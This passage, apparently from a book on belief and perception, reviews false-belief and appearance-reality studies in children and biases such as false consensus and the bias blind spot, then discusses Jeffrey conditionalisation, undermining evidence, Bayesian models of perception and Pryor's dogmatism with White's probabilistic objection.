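The test with Mary and the moved sweet is a *false-belief task*. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version in 1983, using two stories, and PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces their summary of the results. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six did, as did 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explained few of the mistakes, since four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object was at first in only about 20 per cent of cases.

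Later research confirmed the pattern. At two and a half, children give the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time. At about three years and eight months they are right half the time, and from the age of four they do better than chance. The youngest children consistently answer with what they themselves know, since they would be right half the time if they were guessing.

In another task, an experimenter shows a child a crayon box, opens it to reveal birthday candles, and asks what the child had thought was inside before it was opened. Many three-year-olds say candles. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, combined earlier studies and analysed data from more than 1,200 children aged three to five. Three-year-olds were better at reporting their own earlier belief than at predicting another person's, and the reverse was true of older children.

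The Turkish study used a chocolate box containing crayons. The 316 children in its first experiment, who were nearly four and a half on average, were better at reporting their own earlier belief than another person's belief. This doesn't fit Sobel's finding for older children. Having a separate verb for false belief may have helped the Turkish children, but that alone would not explain why it helped more with their own beliefs.

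From about the age of four, when children start to pass false-belief tasks, many begin to fail much easier ones, which seemed to cast doubt on the false-belief test itself. In the easier tasks, a character sees an object move to a new place, leaves briefly and comes back. The children wrongly predict that the character will look in the old place. Perhaps four-year-olds pass false-belief tasks without understanding false beliefs, by assuming that anyone who can't see an object will look in the wrong place. Alternatively, the answer to the easier question may be so obvious that children suspect a trick.

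Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks*, tested these explanations with 165 children aged four to seven. When they made the questions less odd, the children passed both true and false belief tasks, even in versions where following the simple rule would have made them fail. This is good evidence that most children understand false beliefs by about four.

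It is less clear whether toddlers do. Well-known experiments seemed to show that two-year-olds look towards the place where a mistaken person will search, but attempts to repeat them have failed. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in many laboratories, comparing someone who knows where something is with someone who doesn't. The eye movements of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted. The toddlers may not have understood the difference, or the task may have been too hard for other reasons.

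### The sponge that looked like a rock

In 1983 John Flavell, Eleanor Flavell and Frances Green published experiments in which children had to separate how a thing looks from what it is. In one, young children squeezed a sponge that looked like a rock. When asked what it looked like and what it really was, many three-year-olds answered "a sponge" both times. But when a coloured filter made a white object look red, many said that it looked red and really was red.

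In each case, the children gave one answer to two different questions, but their mistakes were opposite. With the sponge, they said what they knew the object was instead of how it looked. With the filter, they gave the object's apparent colour as its real one. Only the filter case resembles projection as Jaynes described it.

Three-year-olds probably understand more about appearances than their answers suggest. The wording of the questions may have caused many of their errors. In 2000 William Sapp, Kang Lee and Darwin Muir asked three-year-olds to choose objects for particular purposes instead of describing them. If the experimenter needed to wipe up some water, a child could hand over the sponge that looked like a rock. Most of the children did well, although they failed the usual questions. Gedeon Deák and colleagues later found that children who repeated an answer in Flavell's task also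 tended to do so when asked two questions about ordinary objects that didn't look misleading.

### Adults who know the tune

Adults have no difficulty with these tasks, but knowing an answer can still distort their judgement of what others know. For her 1990 Stanford doctoral dissertation, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners named 3 of 120.

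The tappers heard the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. The tappers knew this, so they weren't making the three-year-old's mistake, but they greatly underestimated how much the difference mattered.

Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found a smaller effect in 2007 using a false-belief task for adults. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister then moves it. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container when she returned. Those who didn't know where the violin had gone put the chance that she would look in the blue container at 71 per cent on average. Those who knew it was in a red container, which now stood where the blue one had been, put that chance at 59 per cent. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment with larger samples in 2014 and found a considerably weaker effect.

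### Expecting others to agree

If people take their own view to be how things are, they should expect others to share it. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of students would agree too, while those who refused estimated that only 33 per cent would agree. The researchers called this the *false consensus effect*.

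Despite the name, these estimates can be reasonable. Suppose Ann has no idea what share of students would wear the board, and considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. She then learns that she herself would. This raises the share she should expect from 1/2 to 2/3. If she learns instead that she would refuse, it falls to 1/3. The students' averages were close to these figures. Robyn Dawes used this reasoning in 1989 to argue that a person's own choice is evidence about other people, and that someone with no other evidence should use it.

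The estimates become unreasonable when people have better evidence and neglect it. In 1994, Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found that participants gave their own answers more weight than other people's, even when they had information about how others had answered. The basic effect is robust. In 2018, *Many Labs 2*, a large international replication project, repeated two of the 1977 study's other scenarios with thousands of participants and again found large effects. But those results don't show how much of the effect is error.

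*Generalizing From One Example* describes a dispute over whether people literally see pictures in their minds or whether "I saw it in my mind" is only a figure of speech. Francis Galton surveyed people in the nineteenth century and found that some have vivid mental images and others, about 3 per cent, have none. Both groups had wrongly assumed that everyone was like them. Those without images had concluded that the others were exaggerating or speaking in metaphors, so they dismissed the reports that could have corrected them.

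### Two counts of the same game

Ross and Andrew Ward thought that an assumption they called *naive realism* lay behind such mistakes. People assume they see things as they really are, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree. When someone disagrees, they conclude that the other person is uninformed, unreasonable or biased.

One of their main examples was *They Saw a Game* (1954), a study by Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril. In November 1951, Dartmouth and Princeton played a rough game of American football in which Princeton's star player broke his nose and a Dartmouth player broke his leg. Hastorf and Cantril later showed students from both universities a film of the game and asked them to note every rule violation. The table gives the average counts.

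| Viewers | Breaches by Dartmouth | Breaches by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups agreed closely about Princeton's fouls and disagreed only about Dartmouth's. Hastorf and Cantril went much too far when they concluded that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe. The film showed every viewer the same tackles, and the students were applying the same rule book. Since their counts of Dartmouth's fouls differed, at least one group was wrong, which is possible only if there was a fact about how many fouls Dartmouth committed.

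Some students in the study may also have reported what loyalty required rather than what they saw, and students at different universities may differ in other ways. Dan Kahan and colleagues dealt with the second problem in *They Saw a Protest* (2012). They showed 202 Americans a video of a demonstration and told a randomly chosen group that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic, and the rest that they were outside a military recruitment centre. People with the same political outlook gave different answers about whether the protesters had blocked or threatened anyone, depending on what they thought the protest was about. But this experiment also relied on what people reported, so it can't show whether they saw different things or judged the same things differently.

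### Seeing bias only in other people

In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Ross asked people how susceptible they and the average American were to several common biases. People generally considered themselves less biased, a tendency the researchers called the *bias blind spot*. In a further experiment, participants compared themselves with other students on various qualities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Of those who had placed themselves above average, only about a quarter conceded that this applied to them. Most of the others insisted that their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

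Moore's paradox explains a small part of why a belief looks like a fact to the person who holds it. People can't reasonably hold a particular opinion while believing it is false. But they can admit without contradiction that they are as prone to bias as anyone else, just as an author can admit that their book contains errors. Pronin and colleagues suggested instead that people judge others by their behaviour but look for bias in themselves by searching their own thoughts. When they find no intention to be unfair, they conclude that they are not unfair.

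Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the original comparison in 2021 with a larger sample and found the same asymmetry. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from it. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

### What seems to help

Telling people to be fair does little to stop them from favoring evidence for what they already believe. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed this in 1984 with students who supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. They tended to find the study that supported their own side more convincing, even when they were told to be as objective as possible. The bias largely disappeared in another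 group, who were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

The problem may be smaller than that experiment suggests. The students in Lord and colleagues' study said that reading the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. In large survey experiments, one of them also about the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no sign that people generally react to opposing evidence by moving further from it.

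Looking for reasons against an answer can also make people's confidence in it more accurate. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and say how confident they were. People's confidence came closer to how often they were right when they wrote down a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason in its favour.

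The best evidence for training with probabilities comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the organisers scored them by the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores were better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over untrained forecasters, depending on the year.

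The volunteers had chosen to make forecasts in their free time, so other people might gain less. They also answered questions with deadlines and clear outcomes, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Football fans who assign probabilities to "that tackle was a foul" can't score those probabilities this way until they agree on who will decide.

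## Learning the colour of a cloth by candlelight

The driver on the way to the hotel lowered a credence from 0.8 to 0.4 after ten miles without a sign. That calculation used conditionalisation, which applies only to what a person learns for certain, so it treated the absence of a sign as certain. A real driver might have missed one in the dark. People who conditionalise on whatever they seem to see are treating their perception as infallible. They give what they seem to see a credence of 1, and conditionalisation can never lower it afterwards.

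The philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered a more cautious rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His best-known example is a piece of cloth that someone looks at by candlelight. It looks green, but the person admits that it might be blue or even violet. Suppose that Ann is looking at the cloth, that she owns the shop, and that violet cloth sells best. Her credences might change like this:

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence that the cloth will sell tomorrow, given that colour |
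|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Ann can't conditionalise on "the cloth is green", because she isn't certain of it, or on "the cloth is green or blue", because she still gives violet some credence. She may have learned for certain how the cloth looked, but Jeffrey doubted that people can usually put this into a sentence exact enough to account for the change in their credences. He proposed starting from the new credences instead.

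### Jeffrey's rule

*Jeffrey conditionalisation* takes a complete set of rival possibilities, E₁, E₂ and so on, whose credences an experience has changed. For any other claim A:

new credence in A = (old credence in A given E₁ × new credence in E₁) + (old credence in A given E₂ × new credence in E₂) + …

Before looking, Ann's credence that the cloth would sell tomorrow was 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. If looking had made her certain of one colour, the rule would have given the same answer as ordinary conditionalisation. Since her credence in the most probable colour is only 0.70, a second look by daylight can still change her mind.

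Jeffrey's chapter *Probability* gives a more serious example. After examining tissue from a tumour under a microscope, a pathologist has a credence of 1/3 in one kind of cancer, 1/6 in another and 1/2 in a harmless growth. The patient's chances of surviving five years with these conditions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, so the pathologist's credence in survival should be about 0.68. A specialist could reach such credences by eye without being able to describe everything that led to them.

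The rule works only if the experience leaves certain conditional credences unchanged. Ann's credence that the cloth will sell, given that it is green, must be the same after she looks as before. Philosophers call this condition *rigidity*, and Jeffrey shows how it can fail. A bag contains green jelly beans, half of them lime and half mint. Someone pulls out a bean, sees that it is green and also sees its exact shade, and knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Their credence that the bean is mint should now be 2/3, although their earlier credence in mint, given green, was 1/2. If they had learned the colour from a telegram that read only "Green", 1/2 would have been right.

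In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) describes a case in which the way people learn a fact makes a similar difference. Al and Betty each toss a coin behind a curtain, and the audience learns from a sign that at least one landed heads. The probability that both did is 1/3. Suppose instead that the left-hand coin lands heads in full view while the other is still in the air behind the curtain, and nobody can tell whose coin is whose. The audience again learns that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, but the probability of two heads is 1/2. An orthodox Bayesian can get this figure by conditionalising on "the left-hand coin landed heads", much as the opponent in the card game had to consider how an ace came to be face up. Yablo accepts that reply but prefers a rule on which the experience itself can change the probability of each way of getting a head.

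### News about the candle

Ann's look at the cloth would count for much less if she learned that the candle stood behind coloured glass. This would be *undermining evidence*, which shows that her experience was a poor guide to the cloth without giving her independent information about it. James Pryor's *Problems for Credulism* illustrates the idea with a case about testimony. Ernie has an opinion about the species of an animal called Precious, and Ursula, who needn't have any view about the species herself, reports that Ernie is only guessing.

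Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule can't handle undermining evidence. To illustrate the problem, suppose we group blue and violet together as "not green", and Ann starts with a credence of 0.9 that the light is good and 0.1 that it is deceptive, meaning that colours seen in it are no guide to real colours. Before she looks, she treats the shop's lighting and the cloth's colour as independent, so her credence in each combination is the product of the separate credences, as the first column shows. The second column shows her credences after the look raises her credence in green from 0.30 to 0.70 and she applies Jeffrey's rule.

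| Possibility | Before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Green, good light | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Green, deceptive light | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Not green, good light | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Not green, deceptive light | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The rule multiplies both green rows by 7/3 and both other rows by 3/7. Because it uses the same factors for good and deceptive light, colour and light are still independent. Ann now discovers the coloured glass and becomes certain that the light was deceptive. Only the second and fourth rows remain, and her credence in green is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.03), or 0.70. The discovery has not changed her credence, although she no longer has any reason for it to be higher than it was before she looked.

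The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Whenever two questions are independent beforehand and an experience changes credences only about the first, a rigid rule keeps them independent, so later news about the second can't change credences about the first. David Christensen had already argued in 1992 that Jeffrey's rule doesn't account for how background beliefs affect what an experience supports. Under the rule, Ann can be unsure what colour she saw, but she can't reconsider how much evidence the look gave her.

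### Updating on how the cloth looks

Ordinary conditionalisation works well for the coloured glass if Ann conditions on "the cloth looks green" rather than on a claim about the cloth's real colour. Suppose that in good light a green cloth looks green with probability 0.9 and any other cloth with probability 0.05, while in deceptive light every cloth looks green with probability 0.5. Multiplying her starting credences by these probabilities gives the third column of figures, and dividing each product by their total, 0.3245, gives the last column.

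| Possibility | Before | Probability of looking green | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, good light | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.2430 | 0.749 |
| Green, deceptive light | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.0150 | 0.046 |
| Not green, good light | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 | 0.097 |
| Not green, deceptive light | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.0350 | 0.108 |

Her credence in green rises to about 0.80. If she then learns that the light was deceptive, it returns to 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.035) = 0.30. If she learns instead that the light was good, it rises to 0.89. The cloth's green appearance also raises her credence in deceptive light from 0.10 to about 0.15. This is sensible because a cloth that probably wasn't green was more likely to look green in deceptive light than in good light.

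On this model, Ann treats the look of the cloth as she might treat Ernie's opinion about Precious. She is certain that it occurred, and she asks how likely that look would have been if the cloth were green and how likely if it weren't. She can be wrong about the cloth's colour, but the model assumes that she can't be wrong about how the cloth looks to her.

That assumption is open to question. In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, Gallow imagines a neuroscientist who gives someone a drug that makes them an unreliable judge of colour appearances. If they conditionalise on "it appears red", they can't respond properly to news of the drug. Retreating to "it appears to appear red" doesn't help, because another drug could make them an unreliable judge of that too. Even without drugs, people learning to paint often say that snow in shadow looks white to them, until a teacher gets them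 to notice that it looks blue. This casts doubt on the possible reply that nobody can be wrong about how things appear to them.

### Do people have credences about looks?

The model also requires that, before she looked, Ann had credences about how the cloth would look in each kind of light. This seems a lot to ask of someone who was only wondering about its colour. People usually attend to the things they see and not to their experiences of them, as the transparency of experience suggests. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, argues that seeing a red ball on the grass can directly raise a person's credence that there is a red ball there, as well as their credence that they are having such an experience. This fits dogmatism, the view that an experience can justify a belief about the world without prior justification for trusting the experience.

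If credences are tendencies to act, as Ramsey thought, Ann could have had credences about how the cloth would look without ever thinking about it. If it had looked bright orange, she would have been surprised and checked the lamp. Such tendencies are probably too vague to give a figure like 0.05, but so are most people's credences about most things.

Conditionalising on the exact look of the cloth is harder. Jeffrey's jelly bean shows that a particular shade can carry information that the word "green" leaves out, so Ann may lose some of it if she conditionalises only on "it looks green". To use all of it, she needs earlier credences about a shade that she may have no name for and may never have imagined.

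Doing without credences about looks also has a drawback, because it makes it hard to explain why Ann should trust the cloth's look less in strange light. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, an essay on where the new credences in Jeffrey's rule come from, asks why her beliefs about the lighting should matter at all. The natural answer is that a green cloth would probably look the way this one does in good light, but might not in strange light. That answer already relies on how likely the look is in each case, which is a credence about looks.

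### Fixing the strength of a look

Suppose the cloth has a reliable label, so that Ann is already 95 per cent sure it is green. A glance that supports green shouldn't lower her credence to 70 per cent. In 1978, before Weisberg raised his problem, Hartry Field proposed that an experience instead multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, where the odds are the credence that the cloth is green divided by the credence that it isn't. When Ann's credence went from 0.30 to 0.70, her odds rose from 3/7 to 7/3, a factor of about 5.4. The same factor would take her from 0.95 to 0.99.

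Field's proposal also makes the order of experiences irrelevant, which seems right for two pieces of evidence about the same cloth. But Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980 that it lets people become nearly certain just by looking repeatedly. Suppose one glance in a dim room raises a credence in green from 0.20 to 0.40. A second, identical glance should add almost nothing, yet applying the same multiplier again gives 0.64, and two more glances give 0.83 and 0.93. The proposal doesn't help with undermining either, because the multiplier is the same whatever Ann thinks of the light. Her credence therefore stays at 0.70 even when she learns about the coloured glass.

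Weisberg used a theorem by Carl Wagner to argue that this dilemma is general, because anyone who insists that the order of experiences shouldn't matter must accept a rule like Field's, and so can't let background beliefs affect the force of an experience. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* challenges Weisberg's assumption that a given experience always changes credences about the same set of possibilities. If Ann already knows that the cloth is green but is unsure about the light, the same experience may change her credences about the light instead.

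### Evidence that depends on the light

Gallow's own solution is a new rule. He imagines a woman called Sabeen who sees what looks like a red cube. She has a credence of 0.9 that the light is normal and 0.1 that it is a trick light, and she thought beforehand that the cube was equally likely to be red or green. To make the colour and the light clearly independent, Gallow lets a coin decide the colour and a die decide the light. On his account, Sabeen's evidence depends on the light. If it is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is a trick light, she has no evidence about the colour at all. She should work out her credence in each case separately and then average them:

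new credence in red = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

If she learns that the light was a trick, only the second case remains and her credence returns to 0.5.

This differs from conditionalising on the sentence "If the light is normal, the cube is red", though the two are easy to confuse. Conditionalising on that sentence would rule out only a green cube in normal light, and so would raise her credence in a trick light from 0.10 to 0.18, although a trick light was no more likely than a normal one to make the cube look red. It would also expose her to a Dutch book. Before looking, she would pay 99 dollars for a bet that returns 110 if the light is normal. After looking, she would sell it back for 90, whether the cube had looked red or green, and so lose 9 dollars.

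Gallow admits that the simple version of his rule has limits. Looking at the cube can never change Sabeen's credence that the light is a trick light, even if she thinks trick lights make things look red twice as often as not. The result can also depend on the order of her experiences. He fixes this second problem by having her keep her original credences and a full record of her evidence, and recalculate from the beginning each time. This requires her to remember a lot. The rule also makes her certain that, if the light was normal, the cube is red, so it needs further conditions to allow for ordinary mistakes in good light.

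### Dividing the possibilities more finely

Other philosophers think that Jeffrey's rule needs no repair and that Weisberg applied it to the wrong possibilities. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, describes coming home to see his daughter's new bike after a colleague has claimed, perhaps jokingly, to have put a colour-distorting drug in his coffee. The bike looks green. Jeffrey's rule applies after an experience has changed some credences, but it doesn't require the experience to change only his credences about the bike's colour. The experience could also change how his credences about the colour and the drug are connected. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* makes a related point about Weisberg's own example, a jelly bean in red-tinted light, arguing that updating one credence by Jeffrey's rule doesn't require every other credence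 to be rigid with respect to the bean's colour.

Ann can therefore apply Jeffrey's rule to all four combinations of colour and light. If her new credences in them are 0.749, 0.046, 0.097 and 0.108, the same figures she gets by conditionalising on "the cloth looks green", she will respond to the coloured glass in exactly the same way with either method. The only difference is then that the look model derives these figures from her earlier credences, while Jeffrey's rule takes them as given.

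This makes the rule safe but much less useful. Ann can now use it to work out what to think about tomorrow's sales, but only after she has decided how seeing the cloth should affect her beliefs about its colour, which was the interesting question. The list of possibilities also grows. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* points out that it must cover the lighting, whether her eyes are working properly and whether she is dreaming. Jeffrey's rule was attractive partly because it spared people from describing their experiences in impossible detail, and a list like this is hardly easier to produce.

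According to Miller, Jeffrey regarded rigidity as a condition for using the rule, so he could have said that the rule didn't apply to green and not green in this case. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, notes that this would severely limit the rule, since so much of what people see is open to undermining, and argues that Weisberg's objection fails. Weisberg and Pryor have also softened their positions. Miller reports that in conversation Pryor draws a lesson much like Miller's, while Weisberg would let people update directly on their perceptual states. But a perceptual state is not a claim, so a person can't have a credence in it.

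### Does the visual system do the calculation?

Perhaps Ann's visual system does something like this multiplication when she looks at a cloth, without her being aware of it. Hermann von Helmholtz suggested in the nineteenth century that perception involves unconscious inference, and many psychologists now describe that inference in Bayesian terms.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published a well-known test in 2002. Participants judged the height of a ridge that they could see in a three-dimensional display and feel through a device that pushed back against their fingers. The researchers first measured how precise each sense was alone, and made vision worse by adding noise to the display. If the two senses make independent errors and no height is more likely than another beforehand, a Bayesian should weight each by its precision:

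weight of vision = (1 ÷ σ²ᵥ) ÷ (1 ÷ σ²ᵥ + 1 ÷ σ²ₜ)

Here σᵥ and σₜ are the typical errors of vision and touch. With errors of 2 and 4 millimetres, for example, vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. A ridge that looks 56 millimetres high and feels 51 should then seem 55 millimetres high, with a typical error of about 1.8 millimetres, which is smaller than that of either sense alone. When Ernst and Banks made sight and touch disagree slightly, people's judgements came close to the formula's predictions. People relied mostly on vision when the display was clear, and more on touch as the display became noisier.

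The philosopher Ned Block doubts that such results show perception represents probabilities. In *If perception is probabilistic, why does it not seem probabilistic?* (2018), he points out that brain cells tuned to vertical motion also respond somewhat to horizontal motion, yet something moving vertically in plain view doesn't look at all as if it is moving horizontally. He argues that Bayesian models can succeed without probabilistic representations in perception. Similarly, a fielder who runs so that a ball stays at a steady angle in view can catch it where a physicist would calculate that it will land, without doing any calculation.

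Brain recordings support the Bayesian account more strongly than behaviour alone does. In a 2020 study, Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded many cells in the visual cortex of monkeys that were sorting patterns by tilt, then calculated how well each possible tilt fitted the cells' activity. The fits for all the tilts together predicted the monkeys' choices better than the single best estimate did, so information about uncertainty seems to affect decisions. But Jiwon Yeon and Dobromir Rahnev found in the same year that people choosing among several alternatives lose most of the information in their sensory response before they decide.

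The visual system may therefore track some uncertainty without giving Ann anything like the figures 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. It also responds to different information than her credences do. When she hears about the coloured glass, her credence in green can go straight back to 0.30, but the cloth will probably still look green.

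## Whether seeing a hand is enough to know it is there

Ann had reason to be careful about the colour of the cloth because the candlelight was poor, but she has no such reason when she holds up her own hand in daylight. She doesn't seem to examine an appearance and work out from it that a hand is there. If someone asked how she knew, she would probably say, "I can see it."

Many philosophers have called this kind of perception direct. *Direct realism* is the view that we perceive objects themselves, without first perceiving an inner stand-in for them. *Epistemological Problems of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes several meanings of "direct". The table applies four of them to Ann.

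| Meaning of "direct" | What it implies about Ann and her hand |
|---|---|
| No conscious inference | Ann doesn't reach her belief about the hand by reasoning from other beliefs |
| No inner object perceived first | Ann doesn't perceive the hand by perceiving something in her mind, in the way that a person discovers a burglary by seeing a broken window |
| The object is part of the experience | Ann could not have had this very experience without the hand |
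| Justification that rests on no other | Ann's justification for believing that the hand is there doesn't depend on her justification for believing anything else |

Perception can be direct in one of these senses and not in another. Most people would agree that Ann makes no conscious inference. But the people who saw the photographed dress as white and gold made no conscious inference either, and they were wrong about its color. The lack of conscious inference helps explain why a belief based on sight feels like a view of the thing itself, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. The other three senses matter more for whether Ann knows the hand is there.

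### The veil of perception

René Descartes thought that people perceive outside objects only through appearances in their own minds. The sun, for example, looks like a small disc although it is an enormous sphere. Descartes argued that this small disc is an appearance in the mind, rather than simply a relation between the sun and the viewer, because he could have the same experience in a vivid dream, with no sun in view. Locke held a similar theory and compared the understanding to a dark closet with a few small openings that let in likenesses of things outside.

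Philosophers call this supposed barrier the *veil of perception*. It supports a sceptical argument about *justification*, which a person has for a belief when it is reasonable for them to hold it:

1. In perception, nothing is directly present to the mind except appearances.
2. Therefore, unless we have a good reason to think that appearances are accurate, we have no justification for beliefs based on them.
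3. We have no good reason to think that appearances are accurate.
4. Therefore, we have no justification for beliefs based on perception.

The third step may seem too strong, since Ann can check what she sees by touching the hand, asking Ben whether he sees it too, or reading about how eyes work. But each check gives her only more appearances, of a touch, a voice or a printed page. The sceptic says she can't use some appearances to show that appearances in general are reliable.

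The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) thought that the first step created the whole problem. He wrote of Descartes's system that "this skepticism is inlaid in it, and reared along with it". He held that hands and tables can be present to the mind as directly as thoughts can, so nothing stands between them and the mind.

Reid had a good point, because the veil is a theory about perception and the evidence for it is weak. Someone who is dreaming may seem to see the sun when it isn't there, but it doesn't follow that they perceive a small inner disc when they are awake. Some later philosophers believed in such inner objects, which they called sense-data. They held that whenever something looks blue to a person, an inner object really is blue. Most philosophers have now abandoned this theory, and many think instead that an experience represents the world as being a certain way but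 is not itself something people perceive.

Rejecting the first step doesn't defeat the sceptic, because the conclusion follows from the second and third steps alone. The first step only makes the second more plausible, and the second has other support. If a fortune-teller predicts a death from tarot cards, the prediction is unjustified unless there is reason to think that tarot cards foretell the future. Perhaps an appearance likewise provides no evidence until someone has a reason to trust it.

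Berkeley tried to close the gap between our ideas and physical objects by arguing that tables and hands are collections of ideas. But he still had to distinguish a real table from a hallucinated one, and he did so by the further experiences each would lead to. A single look therefore can't establish that a table is real, and the sceptic can again ask for a reason to trust it.

### Moore's hands and Pryor's theory

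In 1939, Moore replied to scepticism by holding up his hands, saying "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluding that there are external objects. He admitted he couldn't prove the hands were there, but insisted he knew they were. Most people find the argument unsatisfying, because nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept the premise.

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, defends Moore's idea that a person can know something without being able to prove it. His theory, *dogmatism*, is that when it looks to someone as if a hand is there, the experience by itself gives them some justification for believing it. They don't need a prior reason to trust their eyes, or even to notice that they are having an experience. Pryor compares this to how someone who has justification for believing that it is cold and raining also has justification for believing that it is raining,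 without having to reflect on the first belief.

Despite its name, the theory allows evidence to undermine Ann's justification. If she learns that the room is full of plastic hands, she loses some or all of it. Pryor also accepts that all her experiences could be false. He aims only to show the rest of us how to reject the second step of the sceptical argument without denying anything obvious about perception. He doesn't try to convince sceptics from premises they would accept, and thinks such an attempt is unlikely to succeed.

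Dogmatism fits the way people usually answer questions about what they see. Moretti notes in *In defence of dogmatism* that someone who believes there is an apple on the table will normally explain why by saying "Because I see it". It would be odd to add "and I have reasons to believe that my faculties are reliable". By contrast, someone who reads "0%" on a laptop and concludes that the battery is flat relies on a belief about what the indicator measures. Dogmatists say that sight can justify a belief without a supporting belief of this kind.

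Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why the mere feel of an experience should make a belief likely to be true. He argues that people also need justified background beliefs about what their experiences indicate. Pryor, quoted by Moretti, answers that an experience involves a feeling of "seeming to ascertain" that something is so, which hopes and daydreams lack. This accurately describes what it is like to see a hand, but it doesn't fully answer Kriegel, because people who saw a blue and black dress as white and gold had the same feeling.

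### A hand behind a curtain

Roger White (2006) uses probability to attack dogmatism in *Problems for Dogmatism*. He argues that an appearance can justify a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the ways the appearance might mislead. For example, the hand might be a plastic replica, or the person might be a brain in a vat, with no hands, whose experiences come from a machine.

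Suppose Ann stands in front of a curtain. Behind it there may be a real hand, a plastic replica that looks exactly like one, or nothing. She has a credence for each possibility. When the curtain opens, she sees what looks like a hand.

| Possibility | Credence before the curtain opens | Credence after a hand appears |
|---|---|---|
| A hand appears and is real | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A hand appears and is fake | 0.02 | 0.10 |
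| No hand appears | 0.80 | 0 |

When she conditionalises on the appearance, her credence that there is a real hand rises from 0.18 to 0.90, as a dogmatist would hope. But her credence that there is a fake hand also rises, from 0.02 to 0.10, so her credence that there is *no* fake hand falls from 0.98 to 0.90.

The fall doesn't depend on these numbers. A perfect replica would be certain to look like a hand, so conditionalisation gives:

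new credence in a fake = old credence in a fake ÷ old credence that a hand would appear

No credence is greater than 1, so the division can't make the result smaller than the old credence in a fake. So looking can never reduce Ann's suspicion of a perfect replica.

The calculation also limits how confident she can become that the hand is real. Her credence that there is no fake started at 0.98 and can't have risen. A real hand isn't a fake, so she can't end up more than 98 per cent sure that the hand is real. If a look at the hand ought to leave her 99 per cent sure that it is real, she must have been at least 99 per cent sure beforehand that she wouldn't see a fake.

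This is awkward for dogmatists, who say that Ann needs no prior justification for ruling out a fake. It seems she must already have been confident that there was no fake, and that looking can't have given her this confidence. White concludes that she needed some other justification for it.

*Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a course handout on White's paper, makes the point with one of White's own examples. While Jack is asleep, experimenters draw one of three cards. Depending on the card, they replace his hands with fakes, leave his hands alone, or cut them off and leave the stumps. When Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets, his credence that he doesn't have fake hands should be 2/3. He then lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. This rules out only the stumps, so his credence should fall to 1/2.

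A dogmatist can accept this result, because Jack has a good reason to suspect fakes and most people don't. But seeing hands lowers Jack's credence that he doesn't have fake ones even when fakes are much less likely. Suppose the pack has 1,000 cards, of which one means he gets fake hands, 499 mean he gets stumps and 500 mean he is left alone. When he sees hands, his credence that he doesn't have fake ones falls from 0.999 to about 0.998.

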